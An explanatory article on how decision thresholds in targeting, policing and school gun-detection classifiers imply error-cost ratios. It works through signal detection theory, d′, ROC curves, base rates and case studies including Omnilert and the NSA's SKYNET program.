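# How error thresholds in lethal and high-stakes AI classifiers are set and audited

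## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier sorts cases into classes. Soldiers, police officers and security staff use classifiers with two classes, "target" and "not a target", to help find people and objects that they may want to strike, arrest or search. Suppose a drone camera films a man walking along a track with a long object that may be a rifle or a shovel. Image-recognition software gives the picture a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the case looks more like a target. Somebody must choose a threshold, and the operator or the machine treats any case that scores at or above it as a target. The man counts as a target if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

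Very different systems use a score and a cut-off. Target-recognition software labels vehicles, weapons and people in images from aircraft. Other programs rank people or buildings as candidates for attack, and there a simple request can set the threshold. An officer who asks for the hundred highest names sets it at the hundredth score, whatever that score is. Police face-matching software compares a photograph with a gallery of stored faces and returns the most similar ones. Schools run gun detectors on their security cameras. The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, warns against focusing only on weapons that fire by themselves, because software that rules people out as targets, or marks an area as safe, can also lead to deaths.

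### Four outcomes, three rates

On October 20, 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had just eaten a bag of Doritos. The software, made by Omnilert, scans images from about 7,000 school cameras. It estimates how likely a threat is and sends alerts that meet a set threshold to the company's monitoring staff, who forward the ones that look real (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). A lawsuit by Allen and three other students alleges that the estimate in this case was 90%. School security staff canceled the alert within two minutes, but the principal did not know this and reported it to a police officer at the school. According to the news outlet The Banner, officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, and found the bag.

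The man on the track either has a rifle or doesn't, and his score either reaches the threshold or falls below it, so there are four possible outcomes. An armed man whose score reaches the threshold is a hit, and one who scores below it is a false negative, or miss. An unarmed man who scores below the threshold is a correct rejection, and one who reaches it is a false positive (called a "false alarm" in older writing). Allen was a false positive. A student whom a gunman injured at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert over an alleged miss. The student alleges that the software was running and failed to detect the handgun, but no court has established this. Detectors also produce hits, and Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where one identified six real firearms.

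Counting the outcomes requires ground truth, meaning what each case really was, established independently of the classifier. An analyst can then work out three rates. The hit rate is the share of all real targets that the system flags as targets. The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that it flags as targets. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets. The three are easily confused, since any of them may appear in a brochure as "accuracy", but each is a share of a different total. A false positive rate of 2% means that the system flags 2 in every 100 unarmed people. Where targets are rare, the share of flagged people who are unarmed can be much higher than 2%.

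In Baltimore County, Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring stage had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts sent to schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same flags, fewer than 4 in 10,000 flags led to a required call. The students' lawsuit claims that more than 99% of alerts were therefore false positives, but Matthews rightly objects that some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. Precision depends on whether replicas count as targets, which is a decision about ground truth. The hit rate and the false positive rate are unknown in any case. The hit rate can't be calculated from a log of alerts, because a gun that scores below the threshold produces no alert, and the false positive rate requires a count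 of all the unarmed people whom the cameras filmed.

### Signal detection theory

The theory of this trade-off began with radar. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010) recount in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* that between 1938 and 1945, engineers had to distinguish the echoes of enemy aircraft from the random currents that heat produces in any electrical circuit. A faint echo can look much like a burst of this noise. In *Statistical Decision Theory*, Ashby and Wenger (2023) trace the terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm", later used in the study of perception, to wartime decisions such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine.

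The general mathematics came in the 1950s. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise, and derived the best possible receiver for several such cases. Peterson and Birdsall worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner brought their ideas into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli become sensations. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied them to people trying to spot a light against a uniformly lit background.

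This changed what psychologists meant by a threshold. In the classical account, the senses had a fixed barrier, and a light too weak to cross it went unseen. In signal detection theory, the observer instead receives an impression of some strength, blurred by noise, and chooses how strong it must be before answering "yes". Ashby and Wenger stress that the observer controls this cut-off, called the criterion, and that it shifts with the consequences of errors and the frequency of signals. A classifier's threshold is a criterion in the same sense, but someone can read its value on a settings page and change it.

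### A worked example

In this example, the scores of unarmed men follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of armed men follow one with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. An analyst can shift or stretch a classifier's raw scores onto this scale without changing its error rates. The two distributions overlap because an unarmed man carrying a shovel can score higher than a man carrying a rifle. The example applies four different thresholds to 1,000 armed and 1,000 unarmed men.

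| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False positives | Precision | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 23 | 500 | 66% | −1 |
| 1 | 841 | 159 | 159 | 84% | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 23 | 96% | +1 |
| 3 | 159 | 841 | 1 | 99% | +2 |

A threshold of 1 gives a hit rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. Raising it to 2 cuts the false positive rate to 2.3%, which spares 136 unarmed men, but it also misses 341 more armed men, lowering the hit rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0 catches 98% of the armed men but also flags half of the unarmed ones. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The trade gets worse as the threshold rises, since going from 2 to 3 spares only about 20 more unarmed men and misses another 341 armed men. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is, which the curves don't show. The figures in the precision column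 also depend on the even mix of armed and unarmed men, and would be much lower if armed men were rare.

Thresholds of 0 and 2 each produce 523 mistakes in 2,000 cases, so the classifier is about 74% accurate at either setting. But nearly all the mistakes at 0 are unarmed men treated as targets, while nearly all those at 2 are armed men the system fails to identify as targets. French, writing about software for sorting battlefield casualties, argues that the kinds of errors a system makes matter ethically, so comparing error totals can mislead. This example supports her argument without involving bias or differences between groups.

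Two numbers describe the classifier and its setting separately. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "dee prime", is how far apart the scores of targets and non-targets lie, whatever the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the center, below which a share p of the curve lies. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. At a threshold of 1 the formula gives 1 − (−1) = 2. At a threshold of 2 it gives 0 − (−2) = 2, and at 0 it gives 2 − 0 = 2. The error rates differ wildly and d′ stays put, as it should, because the curves have not moved. The criterion measures how readily the decider says "target":

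c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The criterion c is 0 when the threshold is midway between the two curves, negative when the decider is more willing than that to say "target", and positive when the decider is less willing. Borchert (2012), whose script runs a laboratory game in which players "shoot" armed figures and spare unarmed ones, also treats a negative c as a bias toward shooting. Conventions differ, so anyone comparing published values has to check how each source defines c. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures c from the center of the non-target curve, so a threshold of 1 in the example gives c = 1, while the formula above gives 0.

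In practice, researchers work backward from counts to d′. Landy's example has 60 trials with a signal and 60 without. The observer says "yes" on 47 of the signal trials and 21 of the others, a hit rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 35%. This gives a d′ of about 1.17 and, by the midpoint formula, a c of about −0.2, so the observer has a middling ability to tell the cases apart and leans slightly toward "yes".

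### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, named after the radar receiver, shows a classifier's performance at every possible threshold. It plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Strict thresholds lie toward the bottom left, where there are few false positives and few hits, and lenient ones lie toward the top right. A classifier whose scores carry no information has a d′ of 0, and its curve is a straight diagonal because it flags armed and unarmed men at the same rate. As d′ rises, the curve bows toward the top left corner, where a classifier would flag every target and produce no false positives.

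Changing the threshold moves the operating point along one curve. Only a better sensor or a better model, which moves the classifier onto a higher curve, can reduce both errors together. Suppose a sharper camera moves the center of the armed men's scores to 3, so that d′ is 3. A threshold of 2 still flags 2.3% of unarmed men, but it now catches 84% of armed ones, up from half with the old camera. Wichchukit and O'Mahony illustrate the same shift with a taster checking food for slight rancidity. The taster gets 68% hits at 30% false alarms when the taste is faint, and 80% hits at the same false-alarm rate when it is somewhat stronger. By the formula, d′ rises from about 1.0 to about 1.4.

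A lower false positive rate does not by itself show that a classifier has improved. In the d′ = 2 example, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.4 halves the false positive rate, from 16% to 8%, but it also lowers the hit rate from 84% to 73%, and the classifier is no better than before. A manufacturer who reports only the fall in false positives may have built a better system or may have just raised the threshold, and a buyer needs the hit rate as well to know which. Ashby and Wenger regard the ability to separate these two changes as the main reason for using the theory. In thousands of applications, they write, changing the strength of the signal has mostly altered d′, while changing the rewards and penalties has mostly altered the criterion.

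Analysts often summarize the whole curve with a single number, the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, as Landy proves. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an area of 76%, a d′ of 2 to 92%, and a d′ of 3 to 98%. The area is useful for comparing models but not much use for judging a deployed one, because it includes thresholds nobody would set, while a deployed model makes its errors at the threshold it has.

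d′ stays the same as the threshold moves only if the two bell curves also have the same width. Ashby and Wenger note that many measured ROC curves are lopsided, and that researchers often account for this by giving the targets a wider spread. Scores for armed men could easily vary more, since a rifle may be in full view or half under a coat. If their scores in the example had twice the spread, the formula would give the same classifier a d′ of 1 at a threshold of 0 and a d′ of 2 at a threshold of 2. It is therefore safer to judge a classifier from several points on its ROC curve than from one.

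A classifier's d′ also depends on the cases used to measure it. French describes an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it labeled anything with snow or a light background a "wolf". Such a classifier would earn an excellent d′ if tested on wolves in snow and huskies on grass, but it would mislabel a wolf on grass. French also cites MIT students who altered a turtle so that Google's image software took it for a rifle. She considers opponents in war almost certain to try such tricks, which is a reason to treat a d′ from a test range as optimistic.

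Small tests can also make a classifier look better than it is. If a classifier flags none of 20 unarmed men, its measured false positive rate is 0, and z(0) is infinite, so d′ has no value. Landy describes a standard correction, which adds half a case to each of the two counts, flagged and unflagged, and so turns 0 out of 20 into 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%. This caution is sound, because a classifier that wrongly flags 2.3% of unarmed men, like the one in the example with its threshold at 2, would produce no false positives in a test of 20 about 63% of the time.

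## The cost ratio that a threshold implies

In the example of the 1,000 armed and 1,000 unarmed men, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 spares 136 unarmed men and misses 341 more armed ones. A commander who thinks this is a good trade must believe, perhaps without ever having put it that way, that treating an unarmed man as a target is at least two and a half times as bad as missing an armed one, because 341 is about 2.5 times 136. Every threshold corresponds to a cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a false positive is than a miss, and either can be calculated from the other.

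### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the man on the track is a target, given everything the operator knows about him. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. The operator can strike or hold fire.

1. Striking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
2. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.
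3. Striking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.
4. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: strike when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) starts from the same principle for classifiers in general, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a false positive to the cost of a miss. If a false positive is k times as bad as a miss, the threshold is k / (k + 1), so a threshold probability t implies a cost ratio of t / (1 − t).

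| Threshold probability | Implied cost ratio (false positive : miss) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 : 19 |
| 50% | 1 : 1 |
| 80% | 4 : 1 |
| 90% | 9 : 1 |
| 99% | 99 : 1 |

A commander who allows strikes at 90% and forbids them below it therefore acts as though a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a miss. The ratio climbs steeply at high thresholds, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by eleven. Doctors often use the low thresholds at the other end of the table. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, suggest 5% as a probability of breast cancer that might justify further tests, which implies that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as alarming a healthy woman. A 2% threshold implies that it is 49 times as bad. In their illustration, the lower threshold raises the number of cancers found from 80 to 95 in every 100, and the number of healthy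 women alarmed from 20 to 50 in every 100.

The best-known cost ratio in criminal law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is treated as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. A 90% threshold for a missile strike would then require slightly less certainty than a conviction, even though a strike cannot be appealed.

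Correct decisions can also have costs. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses the fuller form of the ratio, which subtracts the cost of a correct "no" from C_FP and the cost of a correct "yes" from C_FN. This makes a large difference when a strike also kills people near the target. Suppose a suspect is at home with four relatives, each innocent life counts the same, and a real target's own death is not counted. The strike would kill five innocent people if the suspect is not a target and four if he is. If leaving a real target alone would lead to five deaths, the ratio is 5 to (5 − 4), and the strike is justified only if the probability that the suspect is a target is above 5/6, or about 83%. If it would lead to four deaths or fewer, no probability is high enough to justify the strike.

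### The best threshold on the score scale

The rule above needs a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. It is one only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are real targets. If only 60% of them are, a cut-off of 0.9 implies a cost ratio of 1.5 to 1 and not 9 to 1. An equivalent form of the rule works with any score. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the target curve at a given score divided by the height of the non-target curve. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is a target are the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The operator should strike when the likelihood ratio exceeds

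(non-targets / targets) × (C_FP / C_FN)

Swets and his co-authors credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. They note that the likelihood ratio at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. Because of the first factor, the best threshold rises as targets become rarer.

In the example with a d′ of 2, the likelihood ratio at a score x is e^(2x − 2). With equal numbers of armed and unarmed men and a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the best threshold is where 2x − 2 equals the natural logarithm of 9, which is 2.2, so x is about 2.1. Out of 1,000 armed men, the operator strikes 461 and misses 539, a hit rate of 46%. Out of 1,000 unarmed men, the operator strikes 18, a false positive rate of 1.8%.

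If a miss counts as one unit of cost and a wrong strike as nine, those errors add up to about 701 units. A threshold of 2 gives 705, so an approximate ratio is good enough. A threshold of 3 gives 854. A threshold of 1 produces the fewest errors overall but gives 1,587 units, which is worse than the 1,000 from never striking anyone.

Commanders can also confuse the 90% threshold with a demand that 90% of the people they strike be real targets. The 90% is the probability that a man whose score is exactly at the threshold is a target, and most men above it are more likely to be targets. At the 90% threshold of 2.1, about 96% of the flagged men are armed. To bring precision down to 90%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.4, strike 81 unarmed men instead of 18, and accept a cost ratio of only 2.2 to 1. Blackstone's maxim can also be read in two ways. If it means that a system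 should make ten misses for every false positive, a threshold of 1.75 satisfies it, with about 401 misses and 40 false positives, and the implied cost ratio is about 4.5 to 1. If it means a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the resulting threshold produces about 36 misses for every false positive.

### Capping the false positive rate

In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rule that doesn't require error costs. The decider sets the highest tolerable false positive rate, then picks the threshold that gives the most hits within that limit. Swets and colleagues list this as an alternative goal for cases where someone can say that, for instance, a 10% rate is acceptable and anything higher is not. The rule doesn't require a base rate either, which is an advantage on a battlefield where nobody knows how many of the people in view are fighters. In the running example, a 5%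 cap on false positives puts the threshold at about 1.64 and the hit rate at 64%.

Kaivanto and Steel worked out what such a cap implies. With a d′ of 2, the slope of the ROC curve at a false positive rate of 5% is 3.63, so with equal numbers of targets and non-targets the cap is the best choice only if a false positive is 3.63 times as bad as a miss. The figure is 1.36 for a d′ of 0.2, and the same formula gives about 1.5 for a d′ of 3. If a sharper camera raises a force's d′ from 2 to 3 and the force keeps its 5% cap, it now acts as though harm to unarmed people matters less than half as much, relative to misses, as it did before, without anyone having decided that it should. A force that consistently treated a false positive as 9 times as bad as a miss would use the new camera to improve both rates. Its false positive rate would fall from 1.8% to 1.3%, and its hit rate would rise from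 46% to 78%.

A defender of the cap can answer that nobody intended to trade one error against the other. Kaivanto and Steel partly agree. They define the values implicit in a threshold as those that would justify it, which may not be the ones that led anyone to choose it. A cap may also express a moral limit on the risk of being struck that any unarmed person should face, however many armed men escape as a result. That is a serious position, and a cost ratio expresses it badly, but someone still has to defend the number chosen for the cap. Tightening the cap from 5% to 1% spares 40 unarmed men in the example and misses 267 more armed ones, and Neyman and Pearson's method cannot determine whether to make that change. Neyman accepted this, calling the question of which error is more important to avoid "a subjective matter" in a textbook passage that the philosopher Richard Rudner quotes in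 *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

### HIV tests and cracked wings

Organizations have run high-stakes tests for years without asking what cost ratio their thresholds imply. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, the psychologist John Swets (1992) complained that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His examples were blood tests for HIV and inspections for dangerous flaws in aircraft, and his later article with Dawes and Monahan gives the numbers.

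The manufacturers of three widely used HIV tests chose the tests' thresholds and seem to have published no reasons for their choices. One test caught 95% of infected samples with a false positive rate of 17%, while another caught 92% with a rate of 5%. The two were about equally good at telling infected from uninfected blood, so they differed mainly in their thresholds. If there are equal numbers of infected and uninfected samples, the first threshold implies that a miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false positive, and the second that a false positive is slightly worse than a miss. Swets and colleagues found it hard to imagine a good reason for approving both tests for the same settings. The manufacturers had chosen their thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint, and kept them when clinics began testing people, where a false positive can mean telling a healthy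 person that they may have HIV. A drug company turned down an offer of software that would have let doctors set the threshold themselves.

The aircraft data come from a 1970s US Air Force study nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel". Researchers took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy-current displays. The technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Each technician was in effect applying their own cost ratio to the same specimens, and Swets and colleagues found no sign in the published literature that anyone had acted on the results. They also describe airlines and other buyers of cockpit warning systems who specify a high hit rate and say nothing about false positives. An army that ordered target-recognition software on those terms would let the manufacturer set the cost ratio.

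### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Rudner's argument has five steps.

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
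5. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

For the fourth step, Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want much more confidence before accepting the one about the drug, and we would clearly want high confidence before accepting "this man is armed" too. Rudner thought that leaving judgments about the consequences of error to intuition or accident put part of the scientific method out of control, though he did not claim that scientists always weigh those consequences consciously.

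The philosopher Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extends the argument to how data are made. (Inductive risk, a term she takes from Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.) Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxin to rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumors each time. In the last round, seven experts could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless will produce false negatives and perhaps too little regulation, while calling every one a cancer will do the reverse. People who label images for a weapon detector face the same choice about a blurred object that may be a rifle. If they label the doubtful cases "armed", they push the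 classifier toward false positives before anyone sets the threshold, and they distort the ground truth that a later test would rely on.

Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept hypotheses, only report their probabilities. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey but too low for inoculating a child, and the hypothesis "this batch is free of live virus" doesn't specify the use. Jeffrey argued that the cost of a mistake has no definite size until someone fixes an action. If the scientist reports a probability, the physician and the veterinarian can each apply their own costs to it.

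Rudner had anticipated this. To report that the probability is p, he wrote, is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that together they might be fatal to it. He also admitted that physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities. Douglas objects, more practically, that people act on what scientists tell them and can't correct for choices about slides and statistics that they never see. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

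Jeffrey's proposal suits a classifier that only reports a calibrated probability. The same image software might help a guard decide whom to search at a gate and a pilot decide whom to bomb, and a single threshold set by the manufacturer would be wrong for at least one of them. Reporting the probability lets each apply a suitable cost ratio. The proposal doesn't help with a system that must output "engage" or "do not engage". That output already specifies the action, so the costs of error have the definite size that Jeffrey said a bare hypothesis lacks, and no later user will weigh them. Scurich (2022) describes the same necessity in homeland security, where someone must set a threshold before anyone can go on a watch list. Whoever sets the threshold of an "engage" system makes the value judgment for every case the system will classify, even if we agree with Jeffrey that this person was not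 acting as a scientist.

### Hard cases for the cost model

The rule doesn't require a price on a life because, as Jeffrey notes, a choice between two actions requires only ratios between differences in value. It does require some comparison between the two errors, though. Many people object to putting lives on a common scale at all, and those who accept it may be unable to agree on a ratio. Suppose the members of a review board can agree only that a wrong strike is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a miss. The threshold probability could then be anywhere from 83% to 98%, and the hit rate in the running example could be anywhere from 58% down to 17%. The calculation doesn't determine which threshold in that range to use, but it does show that 70% is too low for every member of the board.

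The cost ratio also depends on how often a miss leads to a death. Suppose that one missed gunman in five goes on to kill one person, while a wrong strike always kills. Even if all deaths count equally, the cost ratio is 5 to 1 and the threshold is 83%. Many moral philosophers think that killing a person is worse than failing to prevent a death, and if that doubles the weight of a wrong strike, the ratio becomes 10 to 1. The model can represent this view. It works less well for the stricter view that killing an innocent person is wrong however many deaths it prevents, because that makes the cost ratio infinite and the threshold 100%, which no classifier reaches. People who hold the stricter view and still allow some wars must accept some risk of killing innocent people by mistake. They need a limit on that risk, which is closer to Neyman and Pearson's cap than to a cost ratio.

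In war, misses often endanger the attacker's own troops, while false positives kill bystanders. With the same starting ratio of 5 to 1, a commander who counts one soldier's life as worth three bystanders' lives lowers the ratio to 5 to 3 and the threshold to about 63%. A commander who counts a bystander's life double, on the grounds that soldiers have accepted risks and bystanders haven't, raises the threshold to 91%. The expected-cost rule works with either weighting and gives no reason to prefer one. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could settle their costs separately because each had their own patient, but the commander decides for both groups and belongs to one of them. Decision-makers can count their own interests in peacetime too. Kaivanto and Steel describe a 1971 study of tuberculosis diagnosis that estimated costs by questioning a physician, and the items included the physician's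 self-esteem, reputation and professional fee.

The cost of a miss may also differ from one case to the next. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan summarizes work with B. Zadrozny on systems that must estimate both the probability and the costs for each case. Each case then has its own threshold. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as missing a rifleman who is walking away across an empty field, the threshold for him is 90%. If missing a man who is approaching a crowded checkpoint would be ten times as bad as that, his threshold is 9/19, or 47%, and soldiers should fire even if he is slightly more likely than not to be harmless. Most people would object to this. Some would conclude that a wrong strike should be weighted more heavily than nine. Others would want a floor, so that nobody may kill a person who is more likely than not a non-target, and would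 have to justify it on grounds other than expected cost. Varying the threshold by case also makes it easy for an operator who wants to fire to lower it by imagining a worse miss.

Often the best action is to look again before deciding whether to strike, an option the two-way rule leaves out. A medical paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derives two threshold probabilities of disease for a doctor who can order a test before treating. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and order the test in between, where its benefits outweigh its risks. A drone crew that can keep circling has the same middle option, and the range between its two thresholds widens as another look has fewer drawbacks and becomes more informative.

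## What base rates do to a classifier's errors

In the example so far, half the men are armed. Few real places are like that. A school camera can film thousands of people for years without filming a gun, and even in a war zone most of the people under a drone are usually civilians. Precision depends on the mix of armed and unarmed people, so it can fall sharply while the hit rate and the false positive rate, which are each calculated within one group, stay the same.

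### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false positive rate, and suppose that a system examines N people.

1. N × b of them are targets, and the system flags N × b × H of those.
2. N × (1 − b) of them are non-targets, and the system flags N × (1 − b) × F of those.
3. Precision is the number of flagged targets divided by the number of people flagged, so N cancels out:

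precision = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

With the threshold at 1, the system flags 84% of armed men (H) and 16% of unarmed men (F). If 5,000 of 10,000 men are armed, it flags 4,200 armed men and 800 unarmed ones, so its precision, the share of flagged men who are armed, is 84%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are armed, it flags 84 armed men and 1,584 unarmed ones, and precision falls to 5%.

| Base rate | Precision | Unarmed men flagged for each armed man flagged |
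|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 5% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 190 |

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged man is armed equal the odds before the flag multiplied by H/F. Here H/F is 84/16, or 5.25, so a flag raises even odds to 5.25 to 1 (84%), but it raises odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 19 (5%). For 90% of the flagged men to be armed at a base rate of 1%, H/F would have to be 891. A system that flagged half of the armed men would then need a false positive rate of 0.056%, about one-fortieth of the example system's 2.3% at the same hit rate.

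This weakens the case for capping the false positive rate without considering the base rate. A 5% cap gives a precision of 93% when half the men are armed, but only 11% when one in a hundred is.

### Two meanings of "error rate"

At a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 1, the system flags 16% of unarmed men (its false positive rate), and 95% of the men it flags are unarmed (1 minus its precision). Either figure could honestly be called the error rate, so a salesman could quote 16% and a critic 95%. An unarmed man walking past the camera would care about the false positive rate, since it is the chance that the system will flag him. A soldier with an alert on the screen needs to know how likely the flagged man is to be unarmed, which is the 95% figure.

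Converting a false positive rate into the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged requires the hit rate and the base rate, and people who quote an unexplained "error rate" rarely give either. Scientific American's *Viagra ads and NSA watch lists* uses the critic's measure, the probability that a person whom an algorithm puts on a no-fly list has no intention of killing anyone. The 10% error reported for Lavender, the Israeli army's program for listing suspected militants, also appears to be a share of the people listed, so comparing it with a 10% false positive rate would be misleading.

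### SKYNET

The best-documented example comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The researchers knew of a handful of couriers and looked for other people who used their phones in similar ways. They worked from metadata, meaning records of when and where people used their phones, and described each phone by 80 features of its calls and travel. They searched about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

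The researchers tested the method with seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card that belonged to known couriers. They hid one pair at a time, trained a classifier to tell the other six from 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked how high the hidden pair scored. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to targets. A simple detector, which scored each phone by its closeness to the average courier, flagged 20% of the random phones at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, flagged 0.18% at the same miss rate. That fell to 0.008% when the researchers added training examples from the agency's own reports containing the word "courier". The random forest's two rates correspond to d′ values of about 2.9 and 3.8, well above the example system's 2.

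But if the agency ran the classifier on the whole pool of 55 million at the tested threshold, we would expect 99,000 wrong flags at a rate of 0.18%, or 4,400 at 0.008%. Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which isn't in the slides, so the table below shows precision for three guesses.

| Assumed couriers | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
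| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, 9 out of 10 flagged phones would belong to somebody else even at the lower rate. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reports "error rates of 0.18%" and adds that this could mean about 99,000 mislabeled people out of the 55 million. At that rate, again assuming 1,000 couriers, 99.5% of the flagged people would not have been couriers, but a reader who saw the 0.18% without the 99,000 could think that 99.8% of them were terrorists.

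The researchers also ran the classifier on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", or selected by the agency for surveillance. A random sample of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average. The researchers concluded that they were on the right track. The result suggests that the classifier was finding people who interested the agency, but a tasked phone doesn't necessarily belong to a courier, and the slides give no ground truth for the other 479.

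One of the top scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also lists his employer. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), Zaidan had spent his career covering the Taliban and al-Qaeda and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. He denied being a member. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well leave the same trail as a courier who does. If the label was wrong, the researchers were presenting a false positive as a success.

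#### The criticism and the reply

In 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that the program might have mislabeled thousands of innocent Pakistanis as terrorists and possibly led to their deaths. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) attributes the mistake to the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Separately, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said that there were very few known terrorists to train and test on, according to Nextgov. He added that if the agency had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit".

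Ball's charge is conditional, and it doesn't apply to the couriers, because the researchers kept each one out of the training data before scoring it. The slides don't show whether they also kept out the random phones they tested on. If they didn't, the forest had already been trained to label those phones innocent, and the measured false positive rate would be too low.

Both rates also rest on very small counts. A rate of 0.008% on 100,000 phones is eight phones, and a true rate from about 0.0035% to 0.016% could easily produce eight by chance. That range corresponds to between 1,900 and 8,700 wrong flags. Finding four of the seven couriers is compatible with a true hit rate from 18% to 90%. If the pool contains 1,000 couriers, a random 100,000 phones would include about two, so one or two of the eight "false alarms" might have been real couriers, and the false-alarm rate may be overstated.

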